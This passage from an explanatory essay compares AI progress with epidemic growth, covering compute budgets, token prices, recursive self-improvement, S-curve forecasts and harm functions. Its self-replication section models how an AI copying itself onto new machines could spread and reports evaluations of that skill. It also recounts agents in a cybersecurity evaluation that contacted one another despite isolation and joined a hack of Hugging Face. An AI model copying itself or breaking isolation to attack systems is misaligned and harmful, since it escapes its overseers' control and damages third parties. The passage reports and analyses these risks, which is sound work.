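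A developer can also run more copies without buying chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how five leading developers divide their compute between research, training and running finished models. A developer that raised the share of compute it uses to run models from 20% to 60% would triple its running copies. It could also rent chips from other owners, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

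This kind of reallocation allows bursts of growth that the chip supply couldn't sustain. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A year of monthly doublings would multiply it by 4,096, while the world's computing capacity grows less than threefold. This trend can last only while agents use a small part of the company's compute, unless they come to need far less compute to run.

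Hardware seems to limit the AI industry more than demand does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### What a growing budget buys

Prices also affect how much AI people run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of reaching each score on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the frontier models of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length.

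Suppose, for example, that a company's budget for running models grows by 77% a year. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls to a fifth over that year, the company can buy 1.77 × 5, or about 9 times as much of it. If the price falls to a tenth, the company can buy about 18 times as much.

Suppose the company always uses the newest model and the price per task triples. The budget then covers 1.77 ÷ 3, or about 0.6 times as many tasks as before. If tasks cost more because each copy works on them for longer, the company may still have as many copies running at any moment, but the number need not grow. A year's delay could thus mean 9 to 18 times as much use of last year's level of performance and no growth in use of the newest model.

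Other estimates of the price trend would change these results a good deal. In research for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which would let the company buy 23 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower decline when they included models that were not the best value at their price. The decline also varied with the level of performance, with the cost on a science benchmark falling 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

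Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index that covers the whole range of models on sale, not only the cheapest model at each level. The index compares list prices with a capability score that, like the ECI, combines many benchmarks. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. At the 40% rate, the company in the example could afford 3 times as much after a year.

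This fall was uneven. The prices of existing models hardly moved, and nearly all the change came when more capable models launched at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. February and September 2025 accounted for half of the fall, and from January to July 2026 the index didn't fall at all. A six-month price forecast based on the average rate could easily be wrong by the entire expected fall.

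The problem with capability scales also affects the index. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the contribution of rising capability to the price fall dropped by about half under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. A price at constant capability depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, as well as on their order.

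Buyers care most about the price of a completed task, which depends on the number of tokens and the price of each. Zhu's estimates of this price are compatible with either a fall or a rise. They also can't refute Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold figure, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and use token counts from the summer of 2026 for all the earlier months.

List prices can also differ from what customers pay. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from a peak of $1.15 in March, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp that Fortune (2026) reported in September. Some of this drop probably came from a switch to cheaper models, since frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

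Ord thinks the newest AI capabilities may be getting more expensive, which would limit how widely people use them if it continued. He notes that over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. The cost of the best performance on METR's chart could therefore have grown exponentially, even after large gains in efficiency. He adds that this might not matter much if costs rose only as fast as task length, because an agent that did tasks 3 times as long for 3 times the money would cost the same for each hour of human work it replaced.

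A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether cost limits the use of new AI capabilities by counting a success only if the AI system's run cost less than a set fraction of what a human would charge. With caps from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. So, at least on these software tasks, cost doesn't seem to have kept new capabilities out of reach for long.

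### When an AI system copies itself

In one case the comparison with a virus is nearly literal. An AI system that could get onto new machines, install itself there and repeat the process would grow from its own copies, without an operator assigning it any chips. Call each machine on which it runs a host, and let R be the average number of new hosts that one host gains before somebody removes the system from it. Then

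R = a · s · D

where a is the number of attempts per day, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the number of days before removal. With one attempt a day, a 5% chance of success and removal after ten days, R is 0.5. A hundred hosts lead to 50 more, then 25, and the line dies out after about 200 hosts in all. (In general, the total is the starting number divided by 1 − R.) If the chance of success rises to 20%, R is 2, and 100 hosts lead to 200, then 400. Removing the system after four days instead of ten would bring R down to 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink again.

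Even when R is above 1, a single host can fail to start an outbreak. If attempts and removals both happen at random at constant rates, a line that starts with one host dies out with probability 1/R, or half the time when R is 2.

The number of suitable machines limits how far the system can spread. If K machines are suitable and the system already runs on N of them, a fraction N/K of its otherwise successful attempts will land on machines it already occupies, so the effective R is R · (1 − N/K). Growth stops when this reaches 1, at N = K · (1 − 1/R). With 10,000 suitable machines and an R of 2, growth stops at 5,000 machines. A large model needs rare and expensive machines, so K is small for the most capable systems. If defenders also secured the machines they cleaned, the number of occupied machines would eventually fall.

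A small improvement in capability can make a large difference when R is near 1. If R rises 12-fold, from 0.05 to 0.6, each initial host still leads to only 2.5 hosts in total on average, counting itself. Doubling R from there to 1.2 makes sustained growth possible.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested models on simplified versions of the skills they would need to copy themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But the institute judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. For example, they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. The institute had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

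The 60% isn't the s in the formula. One of the institute's test suites, RepliBench, tests the component tasks separately in a closed environment, simulating outside services where possible. If copying took four independent steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. UK AISI designed RepliBench mainly to support claims that a model is safe. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

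A more recent test, by the research group Palisade, covered more of the process. According to a second-hand account on the website Live in the Future, the best model's success rate rose from about 6% in May 2025 to 81% in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% by installing Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copying itself. Two versions of Qwen did copy their own weights, in 33% and 19% of attempts.

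This difference matters for epidemic-like spread because when Claude installs Qwen, further spread depends on what Qwen can do. The higher success rate would therefore apply only to the first round of copying. A closed model could keep its success rate in later rounds only if it also obtained its own weights from its developer's servers. The site also fits a curve to three points and extrapolates to 95% success by early 2027, but three points are too few to support much of a forecast. None of these tests measured how long copies survive once defenders start looking for them.

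The Hugging Face incident involved many AI agents, but they hadn't copied themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI was already running these agents, so only participation in the attack could spread among them, and only to 1,200 at most. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and moved to contain them. It didn't have to trace them through thousands of strangers' computers, as it might have with a system that copied itself.

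## What drives the growth in each case, and what ends it?

An outbreak supplies its own means of growth, because each infected person can infect others. If I is the number of infected people and g is the rate at which each of them adds to it, then

dI/dt = g · I

The number of infected people grows exponentially because the rate of new infections is proportional to the number already infected. The exponential growth continues until the growth rate, g, falls, either because people meet less often or because fewer of those they meet can still catch the virus.

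AI progress would drive itself as an epidemic does if better AI produced better AI while everything else stayed constant. But since 2019, developers have bought several times more computing power every year and hired many more researchers, so the longer time horizons may simply be a result of this spending.

### If computing power does the work

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what follows if progress depends on compute alone. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. Then

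Y = F(A · C)

Doubling algorithmic efficiency (A) has the same effect as doubling compute (C), because a developer can then reach the same result with half the compute. Researchers call the product A · C effective compute. F is whatever function converts effective compute into a time horizon.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute too:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so over time the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes a matter of months.

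If training and experiments each take a constant share of a developer's compute, then C and A both grow at rates proportional to the growth of the total, and so does effective compute. The last step is from effective compute to the time horizon. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates. In this model that can happen only if F is a power law, which means that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The result is

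growth rate of time horizon = c · growth rate of compute

where c is a constant, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which puts c at about 1. With a doubling time of 207 days, each would grow about 3.4-fold a year. If compute growth slowed to half that rate, or about 1.8-fold a year, the time horizon would take 414 days to double.

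Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between compute and time horizon in two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. If F, the function linking compute to horizon, is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a fit with one shared slope explained most of the variation (an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit). R² rose to 0.949 after they corrected for the Llama models all having the same amount of training data, whatever their size.

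The fit is good, though the line flattens a little for the largest models, and Qwen's horizons are estimates from benchmark scores rather than results from METR's tasks. The test also covers only half of the argument. The halving result also depends on better algorithms coming from experimental compute, and comparing models with identical algorithms can't show that.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under these projections, AI systems complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. Completing them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years relative to the trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they require falls in the slower period.

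In this model, exponential progress needs exponentially growing compute. If a developer used the same amount of compute for experiments every year, A^β would rise by the same amount every year. With β at 1, algorithmic efficiency (A) might go 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8. A constant budget would produce somewhat faster progress, because it buys more compute as chips get cheaper. If developers stopped running experiments and training models altogether, progress would stop. An outbreak needs only people who haven't had the virus yet, not a growing supply of something from outside.

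The model does not easily explain the recent acceleration. METR's time horizons have grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023. If c is 1, compute should have grown as fast, but Epoch AI puts annual growth at 5-fold for training compute and 3.3-fold for the world's AI chips. The leading developers' research compute may have grown faster than these industry figures, or the acceleration may come partly from the choice of test tasks, as Lewis suspects. If neither is true, something besides compute has begun to speed up progress.

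### If AI does the research

AI itself is the obvious candidate for sustaining growth without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, makes no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a loop in which AI keeps improving its own software without more compute. When they added human staff to the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that version still didn't include AI researchers.

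A machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Each improvement makes AI a more productive researcher, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Let r be the number of times AI's research output doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. The table shows how many months each successive doubling of total research takes if AI does all the work, the number of chips stays fixed and the first doubling takes a year.

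| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |

The loop fades when r is 0.8 and accelerates when r is 1.2. At 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

Both r and the reproduction number, R, have a threshold at 1, but the two thresholds separate different outcomes. An outbreak with an R of 0.8 shrinks, while AI with an r of 0.8 keeps improving at a falling percentage rate. At exactly 1, the number of infected people stays level, but AI improves exponentially. At 1.2, infections grow exponentially, and AI improves faster than exponentially. Evidence that r is below 1 is therefore much less reassuring than evidence that R is.

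*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a closer counterpart to R, the recursive reproduction number. It measures how much extra improvement each extra improvement produces in the next generation of AI, much as R measures how many new infections each infection causes. Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit survives testing, training and deployment, and the improvement also makes further progress 4% harder. The number is then 0.5 × 6 ÷ 4, or 0.75, and the extra benefit shrinks with each generation. If all of the benefit survived, the number would be 1.5 and the extra benefit would grow.

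As with the virus, we can't work out the speed of growth from this number without knowing how long each round takes. Burtsev shows that the extra benefit can grow at a rate of at most ln(R)/τ, where R is now his number and τ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research, which he sets at six months. Even if R were 2.8, as in England's epidemic, the extra benefit would take at least about four months to double.

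It is also hard to tell from the speed of AI progress whether the loop sustains itself. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback still shortens the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI) from 24 years to about 21. In another, it rises modestly above 1 and falls back before AGI, which arrives after about 13 years. AI keeps the capability it has gained when the number falls, whereas infections decline once R drops below 1. Burtsev chose his inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts.

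### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the loop's present strength in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each grown about threefold a year. Their estimate of how capability responds to better algorithms, based on Epoch AI's data, implies that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

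Cunningham and colleagues use the productivity gains that AI engineers report to estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to productivity since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, so the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they add that the 9% figure has been rising. The estimate is rough because reported gains range from 1.4-fold to 2-fold in a METR survey of technical workers to about 4-fold at Anthropic, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

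*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a less definite conclusion. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires two returns to exceed 1. The return on efficiency concerns how much research a fixed set of chips can do on tasks that AI already handles, and the return on capability concerns how quickly AI takes over the tasks that only people can do. Both matter because the remaining human tasks slow research if AI only becomes more efficient, and the same chips are spread across more tasks if AI only becomes more capable.

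The central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates. The paper doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounts for more of that uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

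The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself today, when AI does only part of the research. The 49% figure is about what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over tasks while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed.

A deeper disagreement concerns experiments. Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, while *Efficiency vs Capability* leaves it out. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them better, the loop could run on existing chips. Otherwise, extra AI researchers would mostly wait for machines, and progress would again depend on the chip budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. They also report that an attempt to measure how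 far researchers can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive. Until someone settles this, we can't say whether AI progress could continue for long without growing investment.

The loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose the computation a model requires is split equally between two processes, and AI cuts the amount needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Further improvements to that process alone can't bring the gain to 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because they expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others.

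Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct public figures on AI's share of the research. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely on its own. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledged that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

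Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real speed-up could be larger. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up on easily measured tasks doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because the number of chips and staff has also grown.

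### How people respond to the growth

People who see an epidemic growing have a reason to avoid infection, and avoiding it slows the epidemic. Arnold and colleagues estimate that voluntary distancing cut the daily growth of new cases in England from 21% to 6%.

Visible progress in AI tends to attract customers and investors, whose money buys chips for the next models. When Cunningham and colleagues included this economic loop in their model, its strength added to the research loop's, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. They think the economic loop is already operating within individual companies. The companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but outside investors betting on further progress still fund most of their spending.

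Rivalry has a similar effect. Burtsev represents it as extra research effort, which speeds up progress without making the loop more self-sustaining. But companies also learn from one another, and if improvements spread easily, progress can sustain itself across the industry even when it wouldn't within any single company. Similarly, a virus can die out within every household and still spread through a town because people carry it between households.

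Investors can also withdraw their money. If new models disappointed for a year, investors might pay for fewer chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that would slow progress further, which could disappoint investors again. The forecast of one-month tasks by 2033 takes OpenAI's spending plans as given, so it excludes this possibility. Epidemics have the opposite feedback, since people relax when infections fall, which lets the virus spread again.

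Some people in AI respond to rapid progress by wanting to slow it down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both urged a slower pace, though they disagreed about how to achieve it. President Trump called the fears a hoax and rejected new rules. The incentives also differ from those in an epidemic. Someone who stays at home lowers their own risk of infection whatever their neighbours do, but a company that slows down alone mostly gives its rivals a lead.

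### Running out of people

Even if nobody changes their behaviour, an outbreak has to end, because it runs out of people to infect. The simplest model assumes that infected people stay infectious and meet others at random. Let N be the size of the population. A fraction I/N of the people they meet already have the virus, so only the remaining 1 − I/N can catch it:

dI/dt = g · I · (1 − I/N)

While I is tiny compared with N, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is exponential. As I approaches N, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops. The easiest way to solve the equation is to look at the ratio of infected to uninfected people, I/(N − I). Its growth rate works out at exactly g at all times, so this ratio keeps doubling at the original pace even while the growth of I slows. Solving for I gives the logistic curve, an S-shape:

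I(t) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) · e^(−gt))

If an epidemic starts with 1,000 infections in a population of 56 million, about that of England, and initially doubles every four days, the ratio of people who have caught the virus to those who haven't starts at about 1 to 56,000. It reaches 1 to 1 after nearly sixteen doublings, so half the population has caught the virus after about 63 days. New infections peak at this inflection point. Four weeks later, 99% of the population has caught the virus. Doubling the population would delay the inflection point by only four days.

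In real epidemics, people recover and usually gain some immunity. Infections then start to decline once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is 64% when R is 2.8. The same formula applies to an AI system that copies itself.

In February 2026, the presenter John Coogan used the logistic curve in *AI Is Not Covid* to argue against Matt Shumer's comparison. He pointed out that COVID-19 infections could not keep growing exponentially because there are only 8 billion people in the world. About a billion of them had reported infections, so the total could not grow another tenfold. AI, by contrast, has plenty of room to grow if its power depends on energy. But Coogan expected its effects on everyday life to resemble a series of S-curves, with many bottlenecks and time to adjust.

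He is right about the eventual shape of an epidemic, but that shape had little bearing on how much harm delay did in March 2020. A ceiling makes delay less harmful only if growth gets close to it before the harm is done. Knock and colleagues' estimates of deaths and death rates imply that at most about a tenth of England's population caught the virus in the first wave. With nine-tenths still susceptible, an R of 2.8 falls only to about 2.5, so the wave ended because people had fewer contacts. If England had waited for the logistic curve to flatten by itself, about 36 million people would have caught the virus first, and at a death rate of 0.8 to 1%, around 300,000 or more would have died.

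Coogan estimates that AI's energy use could grow by about fifteen orders of magnitude before it equaled the entire output of the sun, but that is only about fifty doublings. If AI's energy use doubled every seven months, as its computing capacity has, it would reach that limit in 29 years. Exponential growth at today's pace must therefore end within a few decades, and limits on electricity supply or investors' patience will probably end it much sooner.

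### An S-curve for AI

Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the Wharton School argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the slowdown might already have started. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper. The S-curve fit the measured horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair because they fitted their curve to minutes, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. They also checked the S-curve only against the data they had used to fit it.

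Ge and colleagues then proposed an explanation in which a model's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. If each follows its own S-curve, reasoning can improve rapidly as basic ability levels off, keeping growth in their product roughly exponential until the last S-curve flattens. They put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. After that, in this model, exponential growth would continue only with another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. They presented this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also considered plausible.

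Later models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the single S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so with an inflection in June 2025, the time horizon could at most double after that. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes that April and GPT-5 had 138 minutes that August, which puts the ceiling at around four hours. On METR's newer tasks, which give GPT-5 a longer horizon, the equivalent ceiling would be about six hours. METR estimated about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide interval, and in May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

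The two-part model is harder to judge. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, and Mythos Preview seems to have exceeded both. Extending the 207-day trend from o3 gives about six hours by April 2026, or nearly ten on the newer tasks. But the model mainly predicts that progress flattens after mid-2026, which is when METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best systems. The ECI shows no flattening so far. Epoch AI's score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, about a year after GPT-5's 150, fits the earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Naam's four months of data on OpenAI's internal research tasks do suggest flattening.

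The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the Wharton paper in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He agrees that every exponential ends, but objects to assuming that it ends around the time the analyst is looking at it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and energy forecasters made a similar mistake about solar power's growth.

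One view is that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. For an epidemic, forecasters can calculate when it will end from how fast the virus spreads, how quickly people recover and how many people can still catch it. For AI, they can estimate what data centres will cost and how fast companies can build them, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, or why larger models keep getting better.

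Fitting a logistic curve to past data can't reveal the ceiling while growth is still far below it. When infections have reached 1% of their ceiling, they are still growing at 99% of the original rate, and data with any noise in them would look the same if the ceiling were a thousand times higher. Epidemiologists don't need to infer the ceiling from the curve, because a census gives them the population size. Nobody has an equivalent number for AI. A ceiling a thousand times higher would allow about ten more doublings, so at one doubling every 207 days the AI trend would last nearly six years longer.

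For people who don't trust detailed forecasts, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting another s years. Counting from 2019, AI's trend had run for seven years, so it had an even chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two.

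But the answer depends on when the trend began. If Ge and colleagues are right that reasoning has driven recent progress, the relevant trend began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and was twenty months old when Alexander wrote. The same rule then gives a 55% chance that it ends within two years.

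## Does harm rise in step with capability?

Even if time horizons keep doubling for another two years, or another seven, that alone doesn't tell us how much damage AI will do in that time. For the virus, the conversion from growth to harm was simple. About 1% of infected people in England died, some weeks after infection, so

deaths per day at time t = f · (new infections per day at time t − L)

where f is the fatality rate and L is the lag. As long as f stays roughly constant, deaths double as fast as infections do.

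The lag made early death counts deceptively low, but anyone who knew f and L could correct for it. Suppose f is 1%, L is three weeks and infections double every four days. A country with 10 deaths today had about 1,000 new infections a day three weeks ago. Infections have doubled just over five times since then, so it now has about 38,000 a day. Three weeks from now, about 380 people will die in a day, whatever the government does now.

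A harm function relates the quantity that grows to the harm it causes. For COVID-19, harm was roughly proportional to the number of infections. Nobody has a harm function for AI, because several other things have to happen before a capability hurts anyone.

### From capability to harm

Suppose a new model can break into a poorly protected company network. It can do damage only if someone has access to it, and developers can restrict access. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview good enough at exploiting serious software flaws to justify limiting it to selected defenders. Someone with access also has to want to do harm, or the model has to do something harmful that nobody asked for, which researchers call misaligned behaviour. Finally, a vulnerable target has to be within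 reach, and its defences have to fail.

As a rough formula,

incidents = U · m · s · e · (1 − b)

U is the number of people with access, and m is the share of them whose use leads to an attempted attack. The chance that the model can do what the attack requires is s, the chance that the target is exposed is e, and the chance that defences stop the attack is b. If 10 million people have access and one in 100,000 attempts an attack, there are 100 attempts. If s is 0.4, e is 0.5 and b is 0.9, two succeed on average.

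A better model that raises s to 0.8 doubles incidents to four. Further gains in s can add only one more, because s can't exceed 1. Releasing the same model to 10 million people after a trial with 50,000 would multiply incidents by 200 if both groups were equally likely to misuse it. A stronger model may also help attackers get past more defences, increase the damage per attack or lead people to try who never would have before. But there is no reason to expect these effects together to double harm whenever the time horizon doubles.

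The virus could cause harm without most of these steps. It spread without anyone intending it to, and ordinary contact exposed nearly everyone. Coogan argues in his reply to Shumer that anyone could get sick during COVID, while AI will hit some office jobs hard and affect people who work with their hands or face to face much less.

Infections also brought almost no benefit, apart from some immunity for people who recovered. Lockdowns did harm by closing schools and businesses, not by preventing infections. With AI, the same capability can often do both harm and good. For example, a model that can help a thief find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the hospital find it.

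A delay in restricting AI allows benefits as well as harm. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the net effect grows too, but whether it is good or bad depends on which was larger at the start. Suppose a capability does 30 units of harm and 50 units of good a month, and both double every four months. After eight months it does 120 units of harm and 200 of good a month, so the net benefit has quadrupled from 20 to 80. If the starting figures were reversed, the net loss would have quadrupled instead.

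### Three harm functions

This example leaves out the benefits for now and assumes that the time horizon is one hour today, that it doubles every four months, and that acting freezes it at the level it has reached. An eight-month delay then allows two doublings, so the horizon quadruples to four hours. The assumed doubling time is close to the 4.2 months that the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives for METR's software tasks since late 2024, at 80% reliability.

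The table shows harm per month, in arbitrary units, under three harm functions. In the first, harm is proportional to the time horizon. In the second, it grows logarithmically, by 5 units each time the horizon doubles. In the third, harm is zero until the horizon passes ten hours, and 500 units a month after that.

| Months of delay | Time horizon | Proportional | Logarithmic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
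| 0 | 1 hour | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 160 | 30 | 500 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 640 | 40 | 500 |

If harm is proportional to capability, the first eight months of delay add 30 units to the monthly harm, the next eight add 120, and the eight after that add 480. As in March 2020, each delay adds more harm than the last, which is a reason to act at once, even with a crude measure.

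If harm rises with the logarithm of capability, every eight months of delay adds 10 units of harm, whenever the delay begins. A government that needs eight months to write a better rule should take the time if the improvement outweighs that added harm.

If harm begins only when the horizon passes ten hours, which is about thirteen months away, an eight-month delay that starts now adds no harm. The same delay starting in six months would end after the threshold and let the full harm occur. A law that takes a year to pass therefore has to be under way within about six weeks, when nobody can yet point to any harm. A threshold can require more urgent action than the proportional function does, but the urgency depends on the date of the crossing, and the monthly harm before then gives no warning of it.

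Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so the effect of delay on expected harm depends on how probability is spread across the possible thresholds. If the threshold is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten doublings of task length, each four months of delay adds 10 percentage points to the probability of having crossed it. Expected harm then rises linearly with time, as it does under the logarithmic function. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be at any task length up to 1,000 hours, the probability of having crossed it roughly doubles every four months, and expected harm grows exponentially.

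### Novices in a laboratory

Many people expect AI to cross a dangerous threshold in biology. By mid-2025, language models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models also help beginners do laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. About half could use the internet without AI, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

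Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group. Both forecasts were too high, and the AI group did not have the predicted advantage.

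AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished the core sequence, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which makes it better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

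The participants' experience helps explain the gap between test scores and results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required careful analysis of genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better on the cell task than people who used it less.

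If harm rose in proportion to benchmark scores, the trial should have found a much larger effect. The results could mean that harm stays flat until capability reaches a threshold, or that it rises slowly and steadily, and one trial at one date can't distinguish the two. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. The researchers also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether participants could find materials and set up a lab themselves.

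Developers' own assessments from 2026 consider different users from those in the trial. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial because a trained team can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model may become useful to experts well before it is useful to beginners. There are far fewer such teams than beginners, and many could already do a lot of harm without the model, so how much harm it adds depends on who has it.

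### A simulated company network

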